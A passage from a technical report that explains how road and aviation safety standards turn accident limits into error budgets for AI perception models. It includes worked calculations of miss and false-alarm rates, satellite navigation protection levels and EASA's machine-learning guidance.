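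Here $R$ is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour itself. The three probabilities are numerical counterparts of the severity, controllability and exposure classes that determine an ASIL. Suppose a vehicle is close behind in 20% of phantom brakings, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. The product is 0.01, so one phantom braking in a hundred injures someone. Dividing $A$ by 0.01 gives $R = 5 \times 10^{-6}$ per kilometre, or one phantom braking per 200,000 kilometres. A similar split can turn an accident rate into an error budget for a single perception model.

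The last step is to work out how far the car must drive without phantom braking to show that it meets the limit. The standard assumes a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and their expected number is proportional to the distance. A car that brakes for nothing at exactly the rate $A$ then has a probability of $e^{-A\tau}$ of driving a distance $\tau$ without doing so. The test should let such a car pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$, so

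$$e^{-A\tau} \leq \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \geq \frac{-\ln(\alpha)}{A}$$

For a confidence level of 95%, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3.0, so the required distance is about 3 divided by the rate. Without the split, the rate is $A$ and the distance is 60 million kilometres. With the split, $R$ replaces $A$, which reduces the distance to 600,000 kilometres.

If the car brakes without cause before the end of the test, it fails. The team may not drive further to make up for the event, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. Depending on how serious the event could have been, they have to modify the system and start a new test. Even a car with half the permitted rate would on average have 1.5 phantom brakings in 600,000 kilometres and would pass only 22% of the time. A car with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one test in four. Engineers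 can choose in advance to allow one event, but the required distance then rises to about 950,000 kilometres.

The shorter distance is reliable only if the three probabilities behind it are. Suppose false braking happens mainly in dense traffic, because reflections from lorries confuse the detector. There might then be a vehicle close behind in 80% of cases instead of 20%, and the acceptable rate would fall to one per 800,000 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues repeat several such warnings from earlier work by Putze and colleagues. If more than one hazardous behaviour can cause the same harm, engineers have to add up the contributions. Figures from human driving may not apply, because an automated car influences its own exposure, for instance by choosing how closely to follow other vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues also note that the split ignores the uncertainty in each of the three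 probabilities.

The Poisson assumption can fail as well. If a motorway gantry always triggers phantom braking, a test fleet that never passes it will record no events, while commuters who pass it every morning will experience one each time. The standard therefore requires the test routes to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently, but the formula does not measure this coverage.

### What the standards for AI and automated driving add

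According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system inside the car and is meant for use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources from which engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements, including the safety requirements that the wider vehicle design assigns to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and functional insufficiencies found during operation. For the pedestrian detector, the definition of inputs might specify the range of light, weather and clothing in which it has to work.

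ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for processes to manage a network's unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, according to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which mentions clauses on monitoring during operation and on human oversight. A network's confidence might help with such monitoring, but the standard sets no minimum confidence and no maximum error rate.

According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests doing this but is vague about how. ISO 26262 does not help much, because it calls for engineers to fix every error they find, and no perception system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres under all conditions. An engineer who follows all three standards may therefore still not know how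 many pedestrians the detector is allowed to miss. BMW's engineers filled this gap with their own statistical models and simulations.

ISO/TS 5083, which covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems, gives no error rate for AI either. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that suggests about as much real-world test driving for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems, in which the driver supervises all the time. This is surprising, since a Level 3 car operates without that supervision and should need stronger evidence. But they also point out that the distance becomes infeasible if engineers calculate it for higher levels as they do for Level 2. If makers follow the draft, most of the additional evidence will have to come from elsewhere, such as simulation.

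UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman originated (Autonomous Vehicle International), is built around a safety case, which Koopman (2024) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. The maker must address machine learning in this argument, including the training data, and track indicators that show when one of its claims no longer holds. If the maker claims that the detector rarely misses cyclists at night, it needs a measurement that would reveal a rise in such misses. The maker chooses the threshold, since UL 4600 prescribes no score that a network must reach. The standard is therefore mostly about assurance confidence, or how well the evidence supports the claim of safety.

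### What the law requires

A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests that makers "could" consider $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an acceptance criterion. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example. The maker defines the criterion and may use another metric, as long as the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

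The figure comes from accident data on cars, trucks, buses and coaches across the EU. Ciuffo and colleagues concede that it does not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, which makers should consider under the regulation where data exist. The indicative limit is therefore probably looser than one based on such drivers would be. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical rules for automated valet parking and allowed it beyond the previous limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, but did not change the acceptance criterion.

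In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They require audited safety management, testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft's central principle, the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

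This partly settles which driver to compare with, because a drunk driver is neither competent nor careful. It does not produce a rate, since accident statistics do not show who was driving carefully. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

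The rules come in two legal forms, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which governs the approval of vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

China has gone further and made its own standard mandatory. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported its release in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3 and Level 4 (where the car needs no human to take over within its operational design domain), but not automated parking. Makers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the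 driver is ready to take over. The standard builds on the UN rules with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The ministry's announcement gives no maximum failure rate.

### One incident per 10,000 hours

In September 2026 China announced that it would lead work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles, with project leaders from China and the United States. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said the main aim was to set quantitative indicators. Li called the failure rate one of the most important and put it at no more than one incident per 10,000 operating hours, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CRI. Engineers would then have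 to divide this rate among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

One incident per 10,000 hours is $10^{-4}$ per hour, 10,000 times the ASIL D hardware limit. The two figures count different things, so this doesn't mean the new standard will be 10,000 times laxer. The table shows what each limit would mean for a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year.

| Limit | What it counts | Events per year |
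|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D: $10^{-8}$ per hour | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal | Fewer than 4 |
| EU footnote: $10^{-7}$ per hour | Deaths | 40 |
| Li's figure: $10^{-4}$ per hour | "Incidents", not defined | 40,000 |

Li did not say what counts as an incident, but it can hardly mean a crash. Koopman's figures for the United States imply about one police-reported crash per 486,000 miles, or about one per 16,000 hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If Li meant such crashes, an automated car could meet the target and still crash more often than the average American driver, let alone a competent and careful one.

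More likely, Li meant errors that usually do no harm because something else prevents the accident. Limits of this size are not unusual for such errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that drifts out of its lane once in 1,000 hours, which may be acceptable because the driver can easily correct it. A driverless car has no driver to correct it, so whether one error in 10,000 hours is safe depends on how often its other safeguards would fail to catch the error. If one error in 1,000 led to a death, the rate would be $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the same as in the EU footnote.

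## How aviation sets acceptable risk and certifies confidence in a position

Regulators publish the acceptable probabilities of failure for large aeroplanes, so manufacturers do not choose their own acceptance criterion. Under section 25.1309 of both the American and the European certification codes, the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Engineers begin with a list of failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of every altitude display, whatever combination of faults causes it. They then assign each one a severity class:

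| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | No calculation required |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ |

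The rule describes acceptable risk only in words, and guidance such as the FAA's AC 25.1309-1B provides the numbers. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The runway camera has at least two failure conditions. If the picture goes blank and the system alerts the pilots, they can climb away and try again, so the failure might count as minor or major. If the system places the aircraft thirty metres from its true position without warning, and the autopilot follows, the result could be catastrophic. Undetected position errors therefore have to be far rarer than losses of position that the system reports.

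The figure of $10^{-9}$ comes from a short calculation, which the guidance sets out:

1. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, or $10^{-6}$ per hour.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the $10^{-7}$ equally among them, which leaves $10^{-9}$ for each.

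The first two steps resemble GAMAB, since they hold new aircraft to the safety record of existing ones. The third is a guess, which the guidance calls arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate and still comply. Regulators have kept the resulting limit even though airline flying has become much safer since they chose the starting figure.

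A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. No test programme could measure such a rate directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components.

### Assurance levels for software

That calculation covers hardware. For development errors, including software bugs, aviation uses assurance levels (DALs, for development or design assurance level), much as ISO 26262 uses ASILs. Level A applies to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to those with no effect on safety. Unlike an ASIL, a DAL doesn't depend on exposure. A runway camera that is used for only a few minutes per flight still needs level A if its errors alone could destroy the aircraft.

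As with ASILs, independence can lower the level. If two independent components protect against the same catastrophic failure condition, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

DO-178C translates the software's level into a number of objectives that the developer has to meet, and into how thoroughly the tests have to exercise the code:

| Level | Objectives | Code coverage |
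|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | 69 | Every decision has come out both true and false |
| C | 62 | Every statement has run |
| D | 26 | None required |

As in ISO 26262, none of this gives a failure rate for the software. DO-178C warns against deriving one from the software level, so the safety calculation for a flight-control computer includes failures of its chips and sensors but not software bugs.

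DO-178C also relies on traceability, which means an engineer should be able to start from any line of code and find the requirement behind it. This is impossible for the millions of weights in a network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer attribute the problem to logic that comes from correlations in the data instead of written requirements. Their explanation is more accurate than that of *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which blames a lack of determinism. A trained network is deterministic, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call its outputs "neither random nor unpredictable".

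### A standard for position uncertainty

In satellite navigation, by contrast, a standard does require equipment to state its own uncertainty and sets how often it may be wrong. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the limits for each type of approach. One of these, LPV-200, lets pilots follow satellite guidance down to 200 feet above the runway, where they must see it to continue. The main figures are:

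- The alert limit is the largest position error that the approach can tolerate. It is 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds an alert limit without a timely warning. It may be at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach, or one approach in five million.
- The time to alert is how quickly the warning must reach the pilots, in this case within 6 seconds.

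The integrity risk is well above $10^{-9}$, partly because an error beyond the alert limit seldom causes a crash. Pilots who reach 200 feet and see that the runway is not where they expected it can still climb away.

The receiver calculates a protection level, a bound that its true position error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. It uses a bound because it can't measure the true error, which it would otherwise correct. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the receiver withdraws the guidance.

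A receiver finds its position by measuring its distance to several satellites. Each distance has errors from four main sources: the satellite's clock and orbit, the electrically charged upper atmosphere (the ionosphere), the lower atmosphere (the troposphere), and the receiver itself. A network of ground stations at precisely known positions, such as the American WAAS or the European EGNOS, measures the first two. It broadcasts corrections, along with a standard deviation for the error that remains after each one. For satellite $i$, the receiver adds up the variances:

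$$\sigma_i^2 = \sigma_{\text{satellite}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ionosphere}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{troposphere}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{receiver}}^2$$

It then combines the satellites. Let $s_i$ be the number of metres by which the calculated height changes when the distance to satellite $i$ changes by one metre, which depends on where the satellites are in the sky. The vertical protection level (VPL) is

$$\text{VPL} = 5.33 \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2 \sigma_i^2}$$

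The factor 5.33 comes from the normal distribution, in which about one error in ten million exceeds 5.33 standard deviations. That rate is half the permitted integrity risk.

If the square root comes to 3 metres, the VPL is 16 metres, which is within the alert limit of 35 metres, and the approach can continue. If a solar storm disturbs the ionosphere and the square root rises to 7 metres, the VPL is 37 metres and the pilot loses the guidance, even if the true error is only one metre.

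### Why engineers inflate the error models

Large errors are more common in reality than a normal distribution predicts, and the protection level depends on those errors. Engineers therefore use an overbound, a normal distribution wide enough that errors beyond any given size are at least as likely under it as in reality.

Suppose most errors from one source fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but one error in 10,000 exceeds 6 metres. Under that distribution, errors this large would occur only about twice in a billion times. To match the actual rate, the engineer has to raise the standard deviation to at least 1.54 metres. The wider distribution accounts for the rare errors but overstates the size of the ordinary ones.

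Another reason for the inflation is that ICAO's limit applies to "any approach". The designers of WAAS took this to include an approach in the worst ionospheric conditions that their monitors might fail to detect. A model that is accurate on average over a year could greatly underestimate errors on such a day.

A protection level is therefore not calibrated in the strict sense. It is inflated, so true errors exceed it much less often than the stated rate. The standard allows this because it limits only how often the bound may be too small. Bounds that are too large reduce availability. In the solar storms of late October 2003, WAAS could not support precision approaches for about 15 hours on one day and 11 on the next.

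### What a neural network lacks

The same scheme could be applied to the runway camera. The network would report a standard deviation with each position, the system would multiply it by 5.33 to get an error bound, and the pilots would lose the guidance whenever the bound was too large. But there would be very little evidence that errors exceed the bound only once in ten million times.

Satellite positioning errors have physical causes that engineers can model separately. For example, the ionosphere delays a signal by an amount that depends on its frequency, so a ground station can measure the delay by comparing two frequencies. Engineers have no comparable way to predict how far a neural network will misplace a runway corner when a shadow crosses it, and the error might be half a metre or thirty metres.

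Satellite navigation also has much longer error records. A ground station that takes one measurement a second collects more than 31 million a year, and because its position is known, it can calculate the error each time. Successive errors are similar, so a year of data is equivalent to far fewer independent measurements, but WAAS has been collecting data since 2003. A developer with 100,000 independent test landings would expect only about six errors beyond four standard deviations if the errors were normally distributed, and almost certainly none beyond 5.33. The developer would have to extrapolate the most important part of the curve. Satellite navigation engineers also extrapolate to some extent, but the physics gives them a reason to trust the result. Retraining a network may also change its errors, so the old record may no longer apply.

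Satellite receivers also benefit from redundancy, because they need four satellites to calculate a position and often have eight or more in view. If one satellite's clock drifts, the measured distance to it will be inconsistent with the other measurements, and the receiver can detect and exclude that satellite. The estimated positions of the runway's corners all come from one network and one image, so a single patch of glare can shift them together. Engineers have nevertheless begun to adapt such consistency checks to landing cameras.

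### What EASA asks of machine learning

Regulators have started to work out how to include a network's errors in the safety calculation. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, starts from the principle that AI should add no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. The paper is not binding, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. At first, EASA will accept only machine-learning components that need level C or lower, and developers may not reduce the level of anything inside them. For now, this rules out a runway camera whose errors alone could destroy the aircraft.

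EASA treats a network's performance differently from how DO-178C treats software. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the network's test results should give "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each of its failure modes. The network's errors would then count towards the hourly limit, whereas ordinary bugs do not. Suppose a misleading runway position is a major failure condition, because the pilots have other instruments and would notice. The limit is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, which allows one such event in 50,000 landings if each flight lasts two hours.

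EASA outlines how to get from a test result to such a probability. For the runway camera, an engineer would first define the failure, perhaps a sideways error of more than 10 metres, and choose a metric that reflects it. The average error would be a poor choice because a network with a small average error can still be 30 metres out on rare occasions. The engineer would then convert the metric into a probability, add a margin for conditions the tests missed, and work out how many errors later processing removes. Finally, they would look for conditions in which errors cluster, such as landings towards a low sun, and restrict the system's use or redesign it. EASA concedes in a footnote that "relating the notion of probability in AI/ML with safety analyses is challenging".

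The margin depends on generalisation, or how well the network performs on data outside its training set. EASA asks developers to put a bound on the generalisation gap $G$, the difference between the error rate in training and the error rate in use. One classical bound, which holds with probability $1 - \delta$ over possible training sets of $n$ examples, is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

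Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. For a VC dimension of one million and ten million training images, the bound is about 0.55. Under this bound, a network with no training errors could still be wrong on up to 55% of new images. To reduce the bound to 0.001, the developer would need about 17 trillion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests using bounds from a large separate test set in the meantime.

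Even a tight bound would be weaker than a protection level because, as EASA notes, it holds only "on average over all inputs". A network might meet the bound and still fail every time at one airport with unusual markings, whereas ICAO's integrity limit applies to any approach.

EASA says developers should minimise aleatoric uncertainty as far as practical and account for the rest "in a way that does not compromise safety". It says they should deal with epistemic uncertainty during development, by collecting better data and defining the operational design domain more carefully. EASA mentions that a network may estimate its own uncertainty and pass the estimate to a monitor, but it doesn't require this or say how accurate the estimate must be.

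The emphasis is therefore on covering the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach EASA has suggested, dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data in each. With ten parameters, such as sun angle, visibility and runway width, and five ranges each, there are almost 9.8 million cells. For performance tests, EASA's Issue 2 suggests covering every *pair* of parameters, which needs only 1,125 combinations. This is feasible, but the tests could miss an error that occurs only when low sun, a wet runway and worn markings coincide.

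EASA expects a monitor to detect out-of-domain inputs during operation, and admits that this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. After approval, the developer should keep checking the original assumptions against "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods", all of which the developer defines. EASA also does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

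### Later drafts and the American approach

In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Proposed Issue 3, which widens the scope to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on its opening chapters, summarises the goal as "bounded and managed uncertainty", since nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. The essay also describes a new concession that lets EASA lower an AI system's assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

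EASA expects the rules it proposed in November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) to "maintain the current level of safety". According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they know a model performs "at an appropriate level" and how they will detect data drift, but it gave no figure for either.

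The industry standard that should supply the technical detail, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the joint committee, gave June 2026 as the target date. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target has since moved to the end of December, and EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December. The first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C.

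In the presentation, the committee called safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also said that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means meeting the error threshold rather than making no errors. The committee named no threshold and left the performance requirements to the designers of the wider system.

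American regulators are working from individual projects instead. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, approval starts with less critical functions and with networks that do not learn in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

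In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation's library published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of an FAA project that ended in September 2024. The report calls for "improved methods to manage uncertainties in AI/ML models", more research on real-time monitoring, and new standards specific to AI, but its abstract doesn't propose an error rate.

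Another study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), presents a design for a hypothetical level A system similar to the runway camera. The system uses cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. The study organises the safety case around three properties: the requirements express what the system is for, the system meets them, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative to existing standards for software such as neural networks, although the study is not FAA policy. Three cameras offer some redundancy, but low sun may dazzle all of them at once. In Issue 2, EASA warns developers about this problem and tells them to check that supposedly independent components have "uncorrelated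 errors".

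## From an accident rate to an error budget for one perception model

The road standards leave it to engineers to convert the accident limit for the whole car into a limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss. The calculation is simple, but the result often depends less on the accident limit than on how the detector's errors cluster in time and how the rest of the car responds to them.

### A worked example

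All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a carmaker accepts $10^{-7}$ pedestrian collisions per hour, or one in ten million hours, caused by the detector missing the pedestrian. Collisions with other causes, such as worn brakes, count towards separate limits.

The carmaker also needs to know how often a miss could matter. Suppose a pedestrian enters the car's path once in every ten hours of driving, which makes 0.1 critical encounters per hour. Suppose too that a miss leads to a collision in only 10% of cases, because the driver usually brakes or the pedestrian steps back. (This factor does the same job as the split into severity, exposure and controllability in the phantom-braking example.) If $m$ is the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian throughout an encounter, then

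$$0.1 \times m \times 0.1 = 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 10^{-5}$$

The error budget is therefore one missed pedestrian per 100,000 encounters. If a million such cars each drove 400 hours a year, they would have 40 million encounters, miss 400 pedestrians and hit 40 of those.

### From encounters to frames

The detector processes one camera image, or frame, at a time, so the engineer has to convert the budget again. At ten frames a second, an encounter that lasts two seconds contains 20 frames. Suppose the detector fails in the encounter only if it misses the pedestrian in all 20. If errors in different frames are independent and each has probability $p$, then $m = p^{20}$ and

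$$p = (10^{-5})^{1/20} \approx 0.56$$

If errors are independent across the twenty frames, the detector could miss the pedestrian in 56% of frames and still meet the budget. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it misses the pedestrian in every frame or in none, so the permitted miss rate is only $10^{-5}$, or 0.001%.

Braking software often ignores a single detection because it may be noise. If it waits for three detections in a row and errors are independent, the permitted miss rate falls to about 10%. The table compares these results with the naive calculation from the ASIL D hardware limit.

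| Assumption | Highest miss rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, one detection is enough | 56% |
| Independent errors, three detections in a row needed | 10% |
| Perfectly correlated errors | 0.001% |
| $10^{-8}$ per hour divided by 36,000 frames | $2.8 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The naive calculation counts every frame, but in the example only two of the 36,000 frames in an average hour belong to a critical encounter.

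A miss rate per frame can also be misleading. A detector that missed pedestrians in half of all frames, at random, would miss a pedestrian in all 20 frames about once in a million encounters, which is well within the budget. Another detector might find pedestrians in 99.99% of frames but never detect people in one kind of dark raincoat, who account for all its misses. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wore that raincoat, the second detector would exceed the budget by a factor of ten, even though its miss rate per frame is 5,000 times lower.

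If the carmaker makes the accident limit ten times stricter and errors are independent, the permitted miss rate falls only from 56% to 50%. Going from independent to perfectly correlated errors at the original limit lowers the permitted rate far more, by a factor of about 56,000, to about $10^{-5}$ misses per encounter. A radar that could brake on its own and prevented nine in ten of the remaining collisions would raise that rate to $10^{-4}$, which would fully offset the stricter limit.

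Real errors lie between the two extremes. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the Zurich start-up Daedalean on a network that detects other aircraft, describes both isolated and correlated errors. Sometimes a network fails on a single frame, where changing one pixel might correct the output, and the next frame is no more likely than usual to go wrong. But where the network had little training data, or the task is harder, an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

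EASA links the isolated errors to aleatoric uncertainty and the persistent ones to epistemic uncertainty. This seems too simple, since fog and low sun cause aleatoric uncertainty and can last for a whole encounter. The report's advice to measure errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions is still sound.

An experiment suggests one way persistent misses might arise. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, trained a network on street photographs and then masked the lower half of the pedestrians it had detected. One internal feature had responded to the lower body in about 85% of cases before masking and responded in 5% afterward. They measured activity inside the network but not how many pedestrians it missed. Still, a network that relies heavily on legs could miss a pedestrian in frame after frame while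 a row of parked cars hides their legs.

### What the example assumes

The calculation multiplies averages, so it doesn't account for any correlation between them. Most of a detector's misses may happen at night, when the driver is also least likely to notice a pedestrian. If half of all misses led to a collision, instead of 10%, the budget would shrink to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per encounter.

The rate of encounters depends on where the car drives. A city taxi might have one critical encounter every hour instead of one every ten hours, and its detector would have to be ten times less likely to fail in each encounter to meet the same hourly limit.

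The number of frames also varies. A child who runs out from between parked cars may be visible for only half a second before it is too late to brake. With five frames instead of 20, the permitted miss rate falls from 56% to 10%, even if errors are independent and one detection is enough.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as a miss. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors about whether an object exists, what class it belongs to, and what state it is in, such as its speed. A detector may find a pedestrian in every frame but place them on the kerb when they are already in the lane. If the car doesn't brake as a result, the error has to count towards the budget even though the pedestrian was detected.

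Finally, components other than the network may also use up part of the error budget. The FAA's *VLS Project Report* describes test flights with a camera-based landing system from Daedalean. On one approach to a runway that was not in the training data, the system slightly underestimated its height and distance because the runway width in its database was slightly off. The system needs that width to work out the scale of the image, so a width 5% too small makes the calculated distance about 5% too short, however accurately the network finds the runway's edges. If database errors cause half of the permitted position errors, the network can cause only the other half.

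### What calibrated confidence adds

With a calibrated model, an engineer can estimate the number of errors without labelled images. The expected number of errors among the outputs that the car accepts is the sum of their chances of being wrong:

$$\text{expected errors} = \sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} (1 - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of output $i$. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 accepted detections, of which 6,000 have a confidence of 0.999, 3,000 have 0.99 and 1,000 have 0.95. The expected number of false detections is 6 + 30 + 50 = 86, which can be calculated without inspecting any images. The formula also holds when errors are correlated, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. Correlation does make the actual number less predictable, since errors may occur in clusters.

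The sum counts boxes with nobody in them, so it helps with false alarms but not directly with missed pedestrians. To estimate misses, the engineer has to look at the boxes the software discarded for their low scores. The expected number of pedestrians among them is the sum of their confidences $c_i$. For example, if the software discards 100,000 boxes with an average confidence of 0.002, about 200 of them contain a pedestrian. This estimate leaves out any pedestrian for whom the network proposed no box.

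One way to include missed pedestrians would be to have the network classify whether the lane ahead is clear. If its confidence were calibrated, one in 100,000 "clear" outputs with 99.999% confidence would be wrong. Adding up $1 - c_i$ over all "clear" outputs would give the expected number of frames in which the network missed a pedestrian. The engineer would still have to group the frames into encounters, because 20 wrong frames may be one pedestrian missed for two seconds or 20 pedestrians missed for a tenth of a second each.

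This method works only if answers given with 99.999% confidence are right 99.999% of the time. To confirm this at a 95% confidence level, a test team would need about 300,000 independent labelled answers with no errors, so the method still needs labels at the start. Once the calibration is established, the engineer can monitor the error rate using unlabelled data from the fleet, as long as driving conditions stay similar. EASA advises analysing a network's calibration carefully, particularly when other software uses the confidences to combine detections over time. It also notes that learned uncertainty estimates make sense only for inputs like those in the training data.

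### False alarms need a separate budget

Missed pedestrians and phantom braking are separate hazardous behaviours. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 therefore requires deriving a separate limit for each, and the detector has to meet both.

The earlier phantom-braking example allowed one event per 200,000 kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one in 4,000 hours, or one in 144 million frames. If a single false detection is enough to trigger the brakes, false detections may occur in at most about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ of all frames. Misses could occur in more than half of the frames in an encounter if errors were independent. The per-frame limit is much lower for false alarms because almost every frame could produce one.

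If false detections are independent, waiting for three detections in a row raises the permitted false-detection rate per frame to about 0.2%, around 270,000 times the earlier limit of $7 \times 10^{-9}$. It also lowers the permitted miss rate from 56% to 10%. A good detector might meet both new limits, whereas testing labelled frames one by one could not show that a detector meets the earlier false-detection limit.

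Correlated errors can also make this calculation wrong. A photograph of a runner on the back of a bus may trigger a false detection in every frame while the car follows the bus, so waiting for three frames would not help. The landing system in the FAA's report had a similar problem when it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges made it look like a runway with a threshold and a far end.

Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the fleet example, rejecting the 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.95 would remove, on average, 50 false detections and 950 detections of real pedestrians. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how many of those pedestrians are in its path and whether it detects them in other frames.

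### Published requirements

Few published safety analyses derive a numerical error limit for a perception model from an accident limit. Burton and colleagues write the requirements for their pedestrian detector as percentages of misses and false alarms per frame, but use letters in place of the values. According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600 requires makers to support their claims about perception with at least these two rates. In their 2021 review, they found no common method for deciding when a car perceives its surroundings well enough.

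Two of the researchers who had compared ISO 26262's software rules with neural networks later worked out a detailed example for a road vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, estimate how often an automated car might hit a stationary car ahead because its lidar detector misses it. They count only errors that matter for this hazard, so a missed car in another lane makes no difference. The derivation has five steps:

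1. Simulation showed that, in the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds in the braking was enough to cause a collision from 40 km/h. At ten frames a second, that is five frames.
2. The tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of a maximum of 55 during the approach.
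3. On driving data from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used upper bounds of 6.7% and 11.0%.
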